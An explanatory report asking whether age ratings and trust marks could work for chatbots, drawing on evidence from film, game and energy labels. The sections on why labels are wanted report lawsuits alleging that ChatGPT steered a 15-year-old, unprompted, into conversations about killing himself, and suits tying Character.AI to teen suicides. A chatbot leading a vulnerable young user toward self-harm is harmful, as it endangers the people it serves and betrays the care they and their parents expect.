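# Could age ratings and certification marks work for conversational AI?

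## What do age ratings and certification marks do, and why are they proposed for chatbots?

A label is a short public statement about a product, meant to guide people's choices. Familiar examples include the age rating on a film poster, the coloured bars on a refrigerator, the safety mark on the base of a lamp, and the warning on a cigarette packet. Many people now want something similar for conversational AI, or chatbots, such as ChatGPT, which generate a reply to whatever the user writes or says.

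The word covers devices that work differently. An age rating gives the youngest age for which someone has judged a product suitable. In Britain, a 15 on a film poster means that the national classification board considers the film suitable for people of 15 and over, and cinemas turn younger children away. A graded scale ranks products against one another, as the European energy label does when it places a refrigerator somewhere between A and G. A certification mark, or trust mark, shows that someone other than the seller has checked the product or the company against a standard. It usually has no grades, only a pass or a fail. The UL mark on American electrical goods is an example. A warning label only states a risk. Strong and mild cigarettes carry the same warnings, so the warning may put people off smoking but can't help them pick a brand.

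Chatbots have had graded labels since at least November 2023, when Common Sense Media (2023), an American advocacy group for children and families, rated ten popular AI apps on a five-point scale. Its founder, James Steyer, called for "a clear nutrition label for AI products". The group now grades by risk. Of eight assessments it displayed together in 2026, three were rated High and five Unacceptable. A scale is most useful when products are spread along it, and a parent would mostly learn from these ratings which products to refuse.

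### The chain from test to behaviour

No label does anything by itself. Each depends on a chain of events:

1. Somebody examines the product. An outside body may run its own tests, which makes the result an independent assessment. Or the maker answers a questionnaire and the answers determine the label, which makes it a self-declared rating.
2. The result appears where people make the choice.
3. People notice it, understand it and believe it.
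4. They act on it, or a gatekeeper acts for them. A gatekeeper is whoever can refuse access on the strength of a label: a cinema, a shop, an app store, the parental controls on a phone.
5. Makers respond. They may improve the product, or they may only learn to pass the test.

A label can fail at any step in this chain, though some labels can work without one or two of the steps. A film's age rating can keep out a 12-year-old who doesn't believe it, because the cinema enforces it. A manufacturer worried about a bad grade may redesign a product before any buyer sees the label. Common Sense Media, whose Youth AI Safety Institute tests chatbots, compares the work to crash-testing cars. Its plan follows much the same chain. It sets standards, tests products against them, publishes scorecards and teaches families to use them. It also presses companies to adopt the standards. The plan has no gatekeeper,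 so it must rely on persuading companies and families.

Chatbots' existing age limits are a small example of a broken chain. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, yet nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used one, including 36% of 9-year-olds, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). The following sections examine the links in older labels first, beginning with whether age ratings change what children play and watch.

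### How a chatbot differs from a film

A film examiner can watch the whole film before rating it, and the rating stays accurate because every audience sees the same film. A chatbot has no fixed content for an examiner to review.

The chatbot a person opens on a phone is a product built around a model, a system that has learned the patterns of language from a vast quantity of text. The product adds its maker's instructions, filters, a memory of earlier conversations and account settings. Several products can use the same model and share a brand name. Common Sense Media, for instance, gives separate grades to Gemini Under 13 and Gemini K-12, the versions of Google's chatbot for young children and for schools.

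OpenAI added a version of ChatGPT called ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. It is meant to filter out content that promotes self-harm, violence or eating disorders, according to Koh (2026) in *Mandate age checks on ai chatbots to protect minors*. When OpenAI's system detects that a registered user is under 18, it automatically moves the account to the teenage version. Which version a 15-year-old gets therefore depends on age assurance, meaning any method of establishing a user's age, such as a typed birth date, an identity document or an estimate from behaviour. If the system mistakes the child for an adult, the child does not get the teenage version.

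The grades can be confusing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" in October 2026. Common Sense Media had earlier given the general ChatGPT 5 a better grade, High. The two assessments date from different months and may rest on different tests, so it would be rash to conclude that the teenagers' version is more dangerous, though a parent who saw only the grades might well do so.

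A chatbot composes each reply afresh by predicting likely text, and even its developers do not know in advance how it will answer, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science. An examiner can therefore only sample replies and estimate how often bad answers occur across conversations, but cannot list everything the chatbot might say.

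The user also shapes what a chatbot says. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, had started using ChatGPT in 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. His family is suing OpenAI. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) reports that, according to the suit, the conversations changed dramatically after he mentioned a book about the Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius, and by late March he was asking the chatbot whether he should kill himself. No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, an examiner who had tested ChatGPT only by asking for help with homework and captions would have found nothing to object to.

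Finally, chatbots change after release. Character.AI offers companion chatbots, which are built around a lasting character and a relationship with the user. It once let teenagers talk freely with these characters. After a series of lawsuits, it blocked under-18s from back-and-forth conversation and left them only one-time stories and videos (CNN, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides*, 2026). A rating issued before the change would have described conversations that teenagers could no longer have. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer, so the product may soon change again.

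People also turn to general-purpose chatbots for company and emotional support, as Habib did with ChatGPT. JCOTS therefore concluded that the distinction between companions and general assistants is not meaningful for policy, which is a reason to rate general assistants too.

Rating a chatbot differs from marking content as AI-made. A mark on a picture or an article shows where it came from, but not whether a 12-year-old should use the program that produced it. Such marks are needed. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found in *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) that 52% of teenagers felt confident of recognising AI-generated content, but a quarter of those confident teenagers failed to identify the AI-generated image in a test. A child talking to a chatbot, however, usually knows that it is a machine, and the concern is what it writes.

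### How many children use chatbots

Most American teenagers use AI chatbots, and so do many children below the official minimum age. The share varies with the question and the sample. The most complete recent figures come from Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 American children. *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 teenagers and their parents. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a larger survey of 5,500 pupils by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity.

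| Source | Who | When | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | US, ages 9–17 | March 2026 | Have used a chatbot | 67% |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | US, ages 9–17 | Published October 2026 | Have used AI in their free time | 65% |
| NPR, on the JED survey | US pupils, ages 9–17 | Published October 2026 | Have used a chatbot | 90% |
| McClain and colleagues | US, ages 13–17 | September–October 2025 | Use chatbots | 64% |
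| Ofcom | UK, ages 8–17 | Published May 2026 | Use AI | 56% |

The JED figure is well above the others, so "about two thirds" is probably the safer estimate for American children aged 9 to 17. Use rises with age. In the March survey, 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot, compared with 77% of 16- and 17-year-olds. When Common Sense Media counted all kinds of AI, including the summaries at the top of search results, the total rose to 86%, with 24% using it daily.

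For a label, how children use AI matters more than how many use it. Among the children who had used AI, 85% had used it for schoolwork and 89% for fun, but 57% had also asked about their health or body, and 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems. The British figure for the most personal use is lower, with 11% of 8- to 17-year-olds telling Ofcom that they had used AI as someone to talk to or as a friend.

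Parents are much more comfortable with some of these uses than others. In the Pew survey, about eight in ten would accept their teenager using a chatbot to look for information and roughly six in ten would accept help with schoolwork, but only 18% were comfortable with emotional support or advice. The same chatbot can do all of these things, and an age rating applies to the whole product. It is hard to see what single age would suit a parent who is happy with homework help but would forbid emotional support.

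### Why people want labels now

The deaths of several teenagers made the subject urgent. In 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, and other families later sued too. The company agreed in 2026 to settle five cases, including hers. OpenAI faces 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco, including one from the Habib family. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says that Mathias had no history of mental health problems and that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into conversations that convinced him life was suffering.

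It is much less clear how often chatbots do this kind of harm. The JED Foundation found that young people who use AI when in distress report worse mental health and more suicidal thoughts, but Kayla Anderson, its head of research, told NPR that the data could not show whether the AI use or the symptoms came first. The psychologist Anne Maheux thinks, based on preliminary evidence, that AI use and mental health may influence each other. JCOTS found little scientific evidence so far of a general causal link between particular design features and emotional harm, but still recommended legislation because the worst cases are so grave. Because of this uncertainty, nobody could yet write a warning label for chatbots as firm as the one on cigarette packets, which rests on decades of measurement.

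Parents know rather little about their children's chatbot use. When Pew asked parents, 51% thought their teenager used chatbots and about three in ten were unsure, while 64% of teenagers reported using them. Children don't always tell adults about problems, either. Among young chatbot users in the Common Sense Media survey, 17% had seen something from a chatbot that they felt was not all right or not meant for their age, and only a third of those had told a trusted adult. In the same survey, 44% of all children had never had a parent talk to them about using AI safely. "We felt that our son is totally safe," Charbel Habib told reporters about Mathias. He believes his son would have stayed away from ChatGPT had he known of a risk. This is the simplest argument for a warning label, though a father's belief can't settle whether one would have worked.

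Parents also can't rely on mandatory safety tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which argues for a testing requirement, points out that no US federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children. JCOTS lists the lack of independent, verifiable safety testing among the obstacles to good policy.

Labels also appeal politically because they leave the product on sale. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a paper for a Washington technology think tank, Ambrose (2026) warns lawmakers against moral panic and opposes age verification and blanket bans, preferring transparency, parental controls and industry standards. A well-made label would fit those preferences. It could also appeal to people who want much stricter rules, because whoever controls access needs some rating to enforce.

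But a label can reassure people who ought to worry. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, accusing it of making unfounded safety claims. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states allege that the 12+ and 13+ age ratings the company claimed for its app were part of a false appearance of safety.

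## Do game and film age ratings change what children play and watch?

How much a parent should trust a 12+ rating on an app depends partly on who chose it and what they reviewed. American film raters watch the whole film. Examiners of boxed video games watch selected footage, and some also play the game. For a downloaded game, the developer usually just fills in a questionnaire, and no one else has to look at the game before it goes on sale. Most of the evidence on whether age ratings work comes from cinemas and shops that sold physical copies.

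### How a film or game gets its rating

In the United States, the Classification and Rating Administration (CARA) rates films. It is a division of the Motion Picture Association, the big studios' trade body, but its raters are ordinary parents. Each must have a child between 5 and 15 when joining and can serve for up to seven years. According to CARA's *Frequently asked questions*, the raters watch the whole film, and each then votes for the rating they think most American parents would choose. A senior rater leads a discussion, and a simple majority decides both the rating and the short explanation that goes with it. NBC DFW reports that at least five raters must see each film and that the panel gets through about three films a day.

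The ratings run from G, for general audiences, to NC-17, which bars children altogether. R, one step below NC-17, is for films with some adult material, and many cinemas refuse to sell an R ticket to anyone under 17 who comes alone. A studio that dislikes its rating can appeal to a board of people from the film business, but two thirds of them must agree that the rating is "clearly erroneous". CARA reviews 500 to 600 films a year and usually hears fewer than five appeals, according to CARA (2024). This may be because the raters judge well or because the two-thirds requirement discourages appeals.

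Nobody can examine a game so thoroughly, because it may last for dozens of hours and each player takes a different route through it. The raters therefore rely on the publisher to show them the worst parts. The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) rates games in North America, and Pan-European Game Information (PEGI) does so in most of Europe. ESRB's *Ratings Process* and PEGI set out similar steps for boxed games:

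1. The publisher fills in a questionnaire about violence, sex, bad language, gambling and so on. Under PEGI, the answers automatically produce a provisional rating.
2. The publisher sends evidence. ESRB asks for a video of typical play that includes the most extreme content. PEGI's examiners also receive the game itself.
3. Examiners review the material. At ESRB, at least three trained raters watch the video and agree on a rating. At PEGI, the Dutch institute NICAM checks games provisionally rated 3 or 7, and Britain's Games Rating Authority checks those rated 12, 16 or 18.
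4. The publisher accepts the rating, or changes the game and tries again. Under PEGI it can also appeal to an independent group.
5. After release, ESRB's testers may play the game to see whether the publisher disclosed everything. ESRB can fine a publisher up to $1 million for hiding content.

In TechRadar's *The secret world of video game age ratings and banning games*, Ian Rice, who runs the Games Rating Authority, described the third step. His examiners have about a day to play each game, with cheat codes to help them move around it. They play the games themselves because developers who film their own evidence "play their games really well, we'd rather they didn't". The examiners want to know what happens when the player falls into a pit of spikes or shoots the hostage. An examiner of chatbots would have the same worry, since the worst replies may come only when a user does something the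 maker didn't plan for.

Publishers also sometimes bargain for a lower rating by changing a game's content. In 80 Level's *Learn How Games Get PEGI Ratings*, Rice gives the example of a publisher who hopes for a 16 but whose game includes an interrogation scene. The scene calls for an 18 because the victim is tied to a chair. If the publisher unties the character, the game may get the 16.

Downloaded games are rated much faster. The developer answers a single questionnaire written by the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), a group of rating boards from several continents, and immediately receives a free rating for each region. Staff from the boards later spot-check games chosen by number of downloads, keywords and complaints. PEGI considers it impractical to examine games before release in online shops, where thousands of new games and apps appear every day. The questionnaire can work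 well if the person answering is honest and knows the game. TechRadar's reporter tried it on a game she knew well and got the correct rating, PEGI 12.

### What happened when teenagers tried to buy

The best evidence on gatekeepers comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency. Between 2000 and 2012 it repeatedly recruited 13- to 16-year-olds to go into shops and cinemas without a parent and try to buy R-rated DVDs, tickets to R-rated films, music CDs with a Parental Advisory label for explicit content, and games that ESRB had rated M, for ages 17 and up. In 2003, the FTC tested 899 shops and cinemas in 39 states. Entertainment industry bodies issued all the labels, and shops and cinemas set their own policies on enforcing them.

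The FTC usually published the share of teenagers who succeeded. The table turns its figures round to show the share whom sellers refused.

| Year of survey | R-rated cinema tickets | R-rated DVDs | Explicit music CDs | M-rated games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 54% | – | 15% | 15% |
| 2001 | 52% | – | 10% | 22% |
| 2003 | 64% | 19% | 17% | 31% |
| 2008 | 65% | about half | about half | 80% |
| 2009 | 72% | 46% | 28% | 80% |
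| 2010–11 | 67% | 62% | 36% | 87% |
| 2012 | 76% | 70% | 53% | 87% |

In 2000 game shops were as lax as music shops, but by 2008 they were the strictest sellers of all because they had started to act on the M rating. The rating stood for the same age throughout, so a clearer or sterner label can't explain the change.

The differences between chains point the same way. In 2008, the FTC (2008) found, Best Buy turned away 80% of the teenagers who wanted an M-rated game but only 38% of those who wanted an R-rated DVD. In the 2012 survey Target refused all 37 attempts to buy a game and yet sold R-rated DVDs to 51% of the teenagers who asked, according to the FTC. Both ratings set the line at 17. Presumably the shops had told their staff to care about one and not the other. (Figures for single chains need care. National Amusements, a cinema chain, sold tickets to 13% of the teenagers in 2008 and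 to 45% in the survey that the FTC (2011) reported, but that means two children out of 15 and then five out of 11.)

ESRB gives much of the credit to its retail council, which works with shops on their policies and sends in mystery shoppers twice a year. But the FTC was also pressing the industry throughout these years and publishing results for each chain by name, and nobody ran a comparison that could separate the effects of the two. Music shops faced the same publicity from the FTC and improved more slowly, which gives ESRB's account some support.

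A law may achieve less than this kind of checking. Selling games and films to children below the rated age is illegal in the Netherlands, but Dutch retailers generally don't comply, according to *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents* (Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof, 2012). In Britain, a shop assistant who sells a boxed game to an underage customer risks a £5,000 fine and six months in prison, though such cases are very rare. Both countries differ from America in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

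The undercover surveys measured single attempts to buy, but a determined teenager can make several. If each shop had the average 13% chance of selling an M-rated game, and the chances were independent, a teenager who tried five shops would get one about half the time. Others could ask a parent or borrow a friend's copy. The FTC did not track what the teenagers did afterwards, so its figures don't measure how many of those refused played the game anyway.

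ESRB's website still lists the 87% refusal rate for games, without a date, among facts about the rating system. The figure is now 14 years old and covers attempts to buy games in shops, so a parent can learn very little from it about games that children download.

### Parents look at ratings, but how many follow them?

Nearly all the recent figures on parents come from the organisations that issue the ratings. The Motion Picture Association's *American Parents’ Views on Movie Ratings* (2026) reports a survey that CARA commissioned from the research firm PSB Insights. In November 2025 PSB questioned 1,502 American parents of children aged 5 to 16, all from families that had recently watched a film. Of these parents, 85% were very or extremely familiar with the ratings, 91% considered them helpful and 83% accurate.

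The association's press release, *MPA Film Ratings Maintain High Trust Among Vast Majority of American Parents* (2026), also reports that 96% look up a film's rating when considering it for their child. This is less impressive than it sounds, because PSB asked parents where they got the information and had them choose from a list that included trailers, television, friends and the cinema lobby. Only the 4% who chose "I do not look for this information" counted as not looking. A mother who happens to see a PG-13 at the end of a trailer is in the 96%, whether or not it affects what she lets her son watch.

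ESRB cites a 2025 poll by Hart Research Associates in which 83% of parents whose children play video games knew of the ESRB ratings, and 77% said they regularly checked them before buying a game. The poll doesn't show what parents do when the rating is higher than their child's age.

Rice's British figures come closest to that. He says that 84% of parents find PEGI ratings useful and 86% trust them, but only about half of those follow the advice, and another 27% use the ratings without always following them. Rice doesn't mind, as long as the parents are making an informed choice, and he has a point. A father who sees the 12 on a box, decides the game is fine for his sensible 10-year-old and buys it has used the label as its makers intended. But such choices make the effect of ratings very hard to measure, because a parent who ignores a rating may buy the same game as one who considers it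 and disagrees.

All these parents were describing their own behaviour, and few people like to tell an interviewer that they don't check what their children watch. Parents also may not know what their children are doing. The Pew survey of chatbot use found that teenagers used chatbots more than their parents thought, and the same could easily be true of games. Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia wrote in support of ESRB's system that "parents who care about the matter can readily evaluate the games". The surveys support that claim, but they are much weaker evidence that parents' evaluations change what children play.

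Parents in *A validity test of movie, television and video game ratings* agreed when the industry marked a product as unsuitable for children, but they disputed many of the ratings for particular ages. They objected most to products rated as suitable for adolescents, mainly because of violence. Age ratings are therefore least dependable for the early teens, when children begin to choose for themselves.

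### Do ratings make children want the forbidden thing?

If children took an age rating as a sign that a game was exciting, the rating could do harm wherever nobody stopped them from playing it. Psychologists have two reasons to expect this forbidden-fruit effect. People dislike losing a freedom and try to win it back, a response called reactance. They also tend to value things more when those things are hard to get.

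In 2003 Brad Bushman and Joanne Cantor reviewed the experiments on ratings and warnings for television, films, games and music. According to a summary by Gosselt and colleagues, these labels made media less attractive to children under 8, more attractive to people aged 8 to about 22, and less attractive to older people. The average effect was small among males (0.25) and practically zero among females (0.003).

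Marije Nije Bijvank and colleagues then tested the idea on games, in an experiment published in *Pediatrics* in 2009. They gave 310 Dutch children aged 7 to 17 one-paragraph descriptions of twelve invented video games, with either PEGI's age symbols or symbols warning of violence, and asked how attractive the games were. HealthDay reports that children of all ages found games with restrictive age labels more attractive, and that the violence symbols appealed particularly to boys. Elly Konijn, one of the researchers, said in Fox News' *Study kids drawn to restricted video games* that the attraction grew with the age on the label and was evident even in 7- and 8-year-olds. Violence labels appealed more to children who generally tended to defy rules.

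Gosselt and colleagues suspected that the result came from the method. A child who reads one paragraph about an unknown game has little except the label to judge it by. In some of the American experiments, the warnings were in bold capitals between asterisks. On a real box, the child also sees a large picture, a title and a description, and the rating is only a small symbol.

They repeated the test with real covers and 657 Dutch pupils, roughly half aged 9 to 11 and half aged 13 to 15. Each pupil saw ten covers of unfamiliar DVDs or games on a laptop, six of which the researchers had altered. For each child, a computer randomly chose whether those six had no age symbol or one for all ages, 12 or 16, and whether they carried warnings about violence, sex and bad language. The children then answered four questions about each cover on a scale from 1 to 10, such as how eager they were to play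 the game.

The age symbols made no difference. On average, children gave covers 6.00 with no age symbol, 6.02 with a symbol they were old enough for, and 6.01 with a symbol they were too young for. The experiment was large enough that it would very probably have detected an effect of the usual size. There was no effect even among the 270 children who most liked thrills and most disliked rules. The content warnings slightly put off the 9- to 11-year-olds, who gave covers with warnings 6.12 and covers without them 6.45.

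The second Dutch experiment is the better guide to how children respond to ratings in a shop. The effect found in the first could still appear where a label is prominent and other information is scarce, as in a television listing. Children may also have overlooked the symbols, though the younger ones' reaction to the warnings suggests that at least some noticed them. Neither experiment recorded what children went on to play or what they told their friends about the ratings, which might matter more than anything on the box. An app-store page with screenshots and reviews is probably closer to the covers in Gosselt's experiment than to the paragraphs in Nije Bijvank's, so a modest age symbol on a chatbot probably wouldn't tempt or deter many children.

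### The same rating can change its meaning

CARA lets its standards change over time. Its raters predict what today's parents would say about a film, and the board replaces them as their children grow up, so a PG-13 film from 2026 may differ from one from 1986. Critics who think the ratings have become more lenient call this ratings creep. *The Effectiveness of the Motion Picture Association of America's Rating System* examined top-grossing films from 1950 to 2006 for ratings creep, and treated young people's exposure to explicit violence and sex as a serious public health concern.

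Ferguson and Markey (2019), in *PG-13 Rated Movie Violence and Societal Violence*, note that other researchers have reported growing violence in PG-13 films. They compared this trend with homicides and youth violence, and found that real violence tended to fall as film violence rose. This is not what one would expect if the films were making society much more violent, though a correlation can't prove that they are harmless. The reported increase is still a problem for the label, because a mother who remembers what PG-13 meant when she was 13 may let her daughter see a much more violent film than she expects.

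Sometimes a board relaxes a standard openly. Until recently PEGI gave a 16 to any game with realistic-looking violence against humans, including *Star Wars Jedi: Fallen Order*. Parents on the Games Rating Authority's panel complained that similar films had lower ratings. PEGI then decided to allow such violence at 12 if the game, typically a fantasy, showed no blood, injury or obvious pain. The sequel got a 12, so anyone comparing the two boxes would have thought it was much milder than the first game.

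Most American parents seem satisfied with film ratings. In the PSB survey, 85% said the films they had seen in the past year had the right rating. Among the 220 parents who disagreed, 72% thought a rating was too lenient and 12% thought one was too strict. So about one in ten of all the parents surveyed had seen a film they thought was rated too leniently.

A label can also be missing. Many games sell loot boxes, packages of virtual items whose contents players see only after paying. Because loot boxes resemble gambling, ESRB and PEGI announced in April 2020 that games containing them would carry the label "In-Game Purchases (Includes Random Items)". Xiao (2023), in *Beneath the label*, checked whether those games carried the label. At the time, the label did not affect the age rating, though under PEGI's criteria of June 2026 paid random items lead to a 16 rating, according to Gamereactor's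 *PEGI explains its "biggest update yet"*.

Leon Xiao, a legal scholar who studies games, first compared the two boards. Of the games that either board had labelled, 60.6% lacked the other's label. The figure fell to 16.1% under a method he considered fairer. This was because most of the mismatches arose when ESRB refused to add the label to older games. He concluded that buyers could generally trust both boards on new releases.

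Xiao then turned to Google's app shop, where IARC's questionnaire determines the label. He took popular games that earlier studies had found to contain loot boxes, and played the unlabelled ones to confirm that the loot boxes were still there. The label was missing from 71% of the games with loot boxes. Most of these omissions were due to IARC's policy of requiring the label only for games submitted after February 2022, rather than to deceit. But the highest-earning games tend to be older ones that their makers keep updating, so the rule exempted many of the games that children were most likely to come across. Xiao's sample consisted of high-earning games and may not represent the whole shop.

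Chatbots change after release at least as much as these games do. A rating scheme that covered only new products would leave out ChatGPT.

### Label or gatekeeper?

When teenagers shop on their own, nearly all the measured effect of age ratings comes from sellers enforcing them. The refusal rate for M-rated games rose from 15% to 87% while the age on the label stayed the same, and shops enforced equivalent labels quite differently for films and games. In the one good experiment with realistic covers, age symbols alone had no effect on what children wanted.

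Shops did need an age limit to enforce. Gosselt and colleagues call a widely accepted rating system a precondition for retailers to act responsibly, and it's hard to imagine cashiers deciding for themselves which games suit a 15-year-old. But the limit doesn't have to be printed on the product. In 2012 the teenagers sent by the FTC also tried to buy unrated DVD versions of films that had been R-rated in cinemas. Shops refused to sell them 70% of the time, the same rate as for the R-rated discs.

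Gatekeepers can impose rules on companies as well as customers. Apple requires games with loot boxes to publish the odds of winning each item, but Xiao cites his earlier finding that only 64% of such games among the top 100 on British iPhones did so. In mainland China, where the law requires disclosure, the figure was 95.6%. Apple's rule evidently has some effect, but in this case compliance was much higher under a legal duty.

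At home, parents decide what children may play, sometimes with the help of console settings that block games above a chosen ESRB rating. The label itself may well matter more here, since parents who want to set limits have few other quick sources of information. No survey described above measured how much the label changes what children play, so any estimate would be a guess.

Some of the checks on boxed games don't apply online. British law makes ratings and age limits compulsory only for games supplied in physical form, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The government considered extending the requirement to online games in 2019 but had not done so by the time of the firm's guide, which says this was because most publishers already used the ratings voluntarily. Steam, one of the largest online game shops, lets publishers display a PEGI rating but doesn't require one, and many don't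 show it. Free chatbots lack even the check a cashier could make on a boxed game, because a 12-year-old can open one in a browser without buying anything.

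## Do energy labels change what people buy?

Energy labels can only influence buyers by informing or persuading them, because stores don't stop anyone from buying an inefficient refrigerator. The labels do this quite well in on-screen experiments. When people spend their own money, the American Energy Star mark still has some effect, but extra information about running costs has had little or none.

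### How a measurement becomes a grade or a star

In the European Union, the manufacturer measures how much electricity an appliance uses in a standard test. For a refrigerator, it then compares the yearly consumption with a reference figure for an appliance of similar size and type to get an index, which the law divides into seven bands. Since 2021, an index of 41 or less has earned an A, and one above 125 a G. National authorities can test models already on sale, but nobody has to approve the grade beforehand, so it is self-declared, like the ratings of downloaded games.

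The index adjusts for size, so the grade shows how efficient a refrigerator is for its kind. A large model with a B can use more electricity, and so add more to the household's bill, than a small one with a D.

The United States has two energy labels. The yellow EnergyGuide label is compulsory and gives an appliance's yearly energy use and an estimate of its yearly running cost, based on national average prices. Energy Star is voluntary and has no figures or grades. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) created it in 1992 to show which products are among the more efficient of their type. To qualify from April 2008, a full-size refrigerator had to use at least 20% less electricity than the legal maximum, up from 15% (Houde, 2018, *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information*).

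Few other countries put running costs on their labels. Brocklehurst, writing about how consumers respond to efficiency labels, explains that energy prices vary by place and over time, and that households use some appliances very differently. A figure that doesn't match a buyer's own bills may be more annoying than useful.

### What happened when everything got an A

The European scale worked best while products were spread along it. As refrigerators improved, more of them reached the top grade. The EU added A+ and A++ for refrigerators in 2003 and A+++ in 2010, rather than making an A harder to earn, which would have downgraded models already in the shops.

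Meanwhile, separate rules were banning the least efficient appliances. By mid-2012, most new refrigerators had to be rated at least A+. A shopper who read A+ as a school grade would have thought the refrigerator was excellent, when it was in the lowest grade that manufacturers could still supply.

In March 2021 the EU returned to a plain A to G scale for refrigerators, washing machines, dishwashers and televisions, and light bulbs followed in September. It set the new thresholds so high that almost nothing would get an A at first. An unchanged refrigerator could drop from A+++ to C. The law provides for another rescaling once 30% of the units sold reach A, or half reach A or B.

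The top grade may matter more to buyers than the rest of the scale. Houde cites a study of Swiss cars, graded from A to G, which found that A-rated cars sold at a premium but cars with other grades did not. If shoppers mainly look for an A, the scale can't help them much when every product has one. Energy grades, like film ratings, can change meaning over time, but the EU announced its change and printed a new label.

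### Choices on a screen

Newell and Siikamäki (2013), in *Nudging Energy Efficiency Behavior*, asked 1,217 American homeowners to imagine they urgently needed a new water heater. Each person made several choices among three models that differed in price and running cost. No model was both the cheapest to buy and the cheapest to run. The economists made 12 kinds of label and showed each person only one kind, chosen at random.

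They then calculated how much extra people would pay for a heater to save a dollar in running costs over its 13-year life. Someone who wanted to spend as little as possible overall would pay exactly a dollar. But most people would rather have a dollar now than in ten years, so the economists also measured how impatient each person was by offering an imaginary choice between $1,000 in a month and a larger sum in a year. The median answer implied a discount rate of 11%, which makes $111 in a year worth about $100 today.

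After allowing for each person's impatience, people who saw only the running cost would pay 80 cents to save a dollar. With the full EnergyGuide label they would pay $1.04, close to the dollar saved. When the more efficient models also carried an Energy Star, the figure rose to $1.50. A European-style letter grade, shown with the running cost, had a similar effect, which Newell and Siikamäki attribute to people learning at school to want an A.

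Whether $1.50 is too much depends on how far we accept people's impatience as a guide to what future savings are worth. At a discount rate of only 5% a year, midway between the two rates the US government uses in its own analyses, buyers who saw the EnergyGuide label undervalued savings by about a third. Adding the star raised their valuation to $1.23 for each dollar of savings. An official who thinks people are short-sighted would welcome that increase, while one who respects their preferences might think the star makes them overspend.

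Adding the range of costs for similar models to the label made no significant difference. Adding information on carbon emissions made most people keener on efficiency but seems to have put off about 15%, perhaps because environmental issues divide Americans politically.

The accuracy of the figures matters too. *Does Better Information Lead to Better Choices?* (Davis and Metcalf, 2014) reports that running the same air conditioner costs from $28 a year in Washington state to $316 in Florida, but the EnergyGuide label gives the same national estimate everywhere. In the study's experiment, 2,440 Americans each made three imaginary purchases. Half saw the usual label, and half saw one with the average cost for their own state.

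On average, people shown local figures and people shown national ones chose about equally efficient air conditioners. But those with local figures bought more efficient ones where it was hot or electricity was expensive, and less efficient ones where they would rarely need them. Their choices would save them about $10 per air conditioner over its lifetime, including the purchase price, and about $23 in the states with the highest running costs. Straight after the experiment, most people couldn't say whether their labels used state or national prices. They had apparently taken the figures as given, which is a good reason to make sure the figures are accurate.

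All these people were making hypothetical purchases, and the label was one of the few things they were shown. A family in a real shop also has to consider size, colour, delivery and which way the door opens. Newell and Siikamäki defend the method by citing a review in which people's stated values averaged about 90% of those inferred from their behaviour, but that review covered quasi-public goods, not appliances.

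### Choices with real money

The economist Sébastien Houde studied refrigerators that lost their Energy Star label. When the EPA tightened its requirement in 2008, 1,278 of the 2,524 full-size models on the American market no longer qualified. One large retailer gave him its sales records for 2008 to 2011, so he could compare sales of the same model in the same shop with and without the label. His main analysis covered about 137,000 purchases by homeowners.

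On average, the star itself was worth $30 to buyers in the lowest of three income groups, $45 in the middle group and $57 in the highest. These are modest sums for a refrigerator that cost about $1,300. Manufacturers had a year to prepare for the 2008 change, but in January 2010 the EPA unexpectedly withdrew the star from 21 models after discovering a faulty test. The retailer's prices for those models soon fell by as much as 15%. The star evidently matters to some buyers in real shops.

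Explaining the savings is less effective. Allcott and Sweeney (2014), in *The Role of Sales Agents in Information Disclosure*, ran an experiment with 23,347 people who rang a big American retailer's call centre about water heaters. For some randomly chosen callers, a computer prompted the sales agent to read out how much an Energy Star model would save. For others, it prompted the agent to offer a $25 or $100 rebate. On some calls, the agent would earn a $25 bonus for selling an Energy Star model.

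The information had no measurable effect. Fewer than 1% of callers in the comparison group bought an Energy Star heater, and the economists could rule out an increase of more than 1.5 percentage points even among callers who heard the information. A $100 rebate did increase sales, and it worked best when combined with the bonus. Together they raised the share of callers buying an Energy Star heater by about 4 percentage points, or by an estimated 22 points among callers to whom agents made the offer. Few callers were in this group, so the exact figures are uncertain.

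The agents' behavior may be part of the explanation. An assistant who listened to more than 2,000 recordings found that the agents followed their instructions on only about a fifth of calls. They tended to save the speech for callers who already seemed interested. This seems to reflect experience more than laziness, since most callers didn't want the more expensive heater at the usual price.

The researchers later surveyed 891 of the buyers. Most knew about Energy Star, and price was the most common reason for not choosing it. The average buyer overestimated the savings. Yet 52% believed they had bought an Energy Star heater when only 2.1% had, which suggests that people can be so familiar with a mark that they assume it is on whatever they buy.

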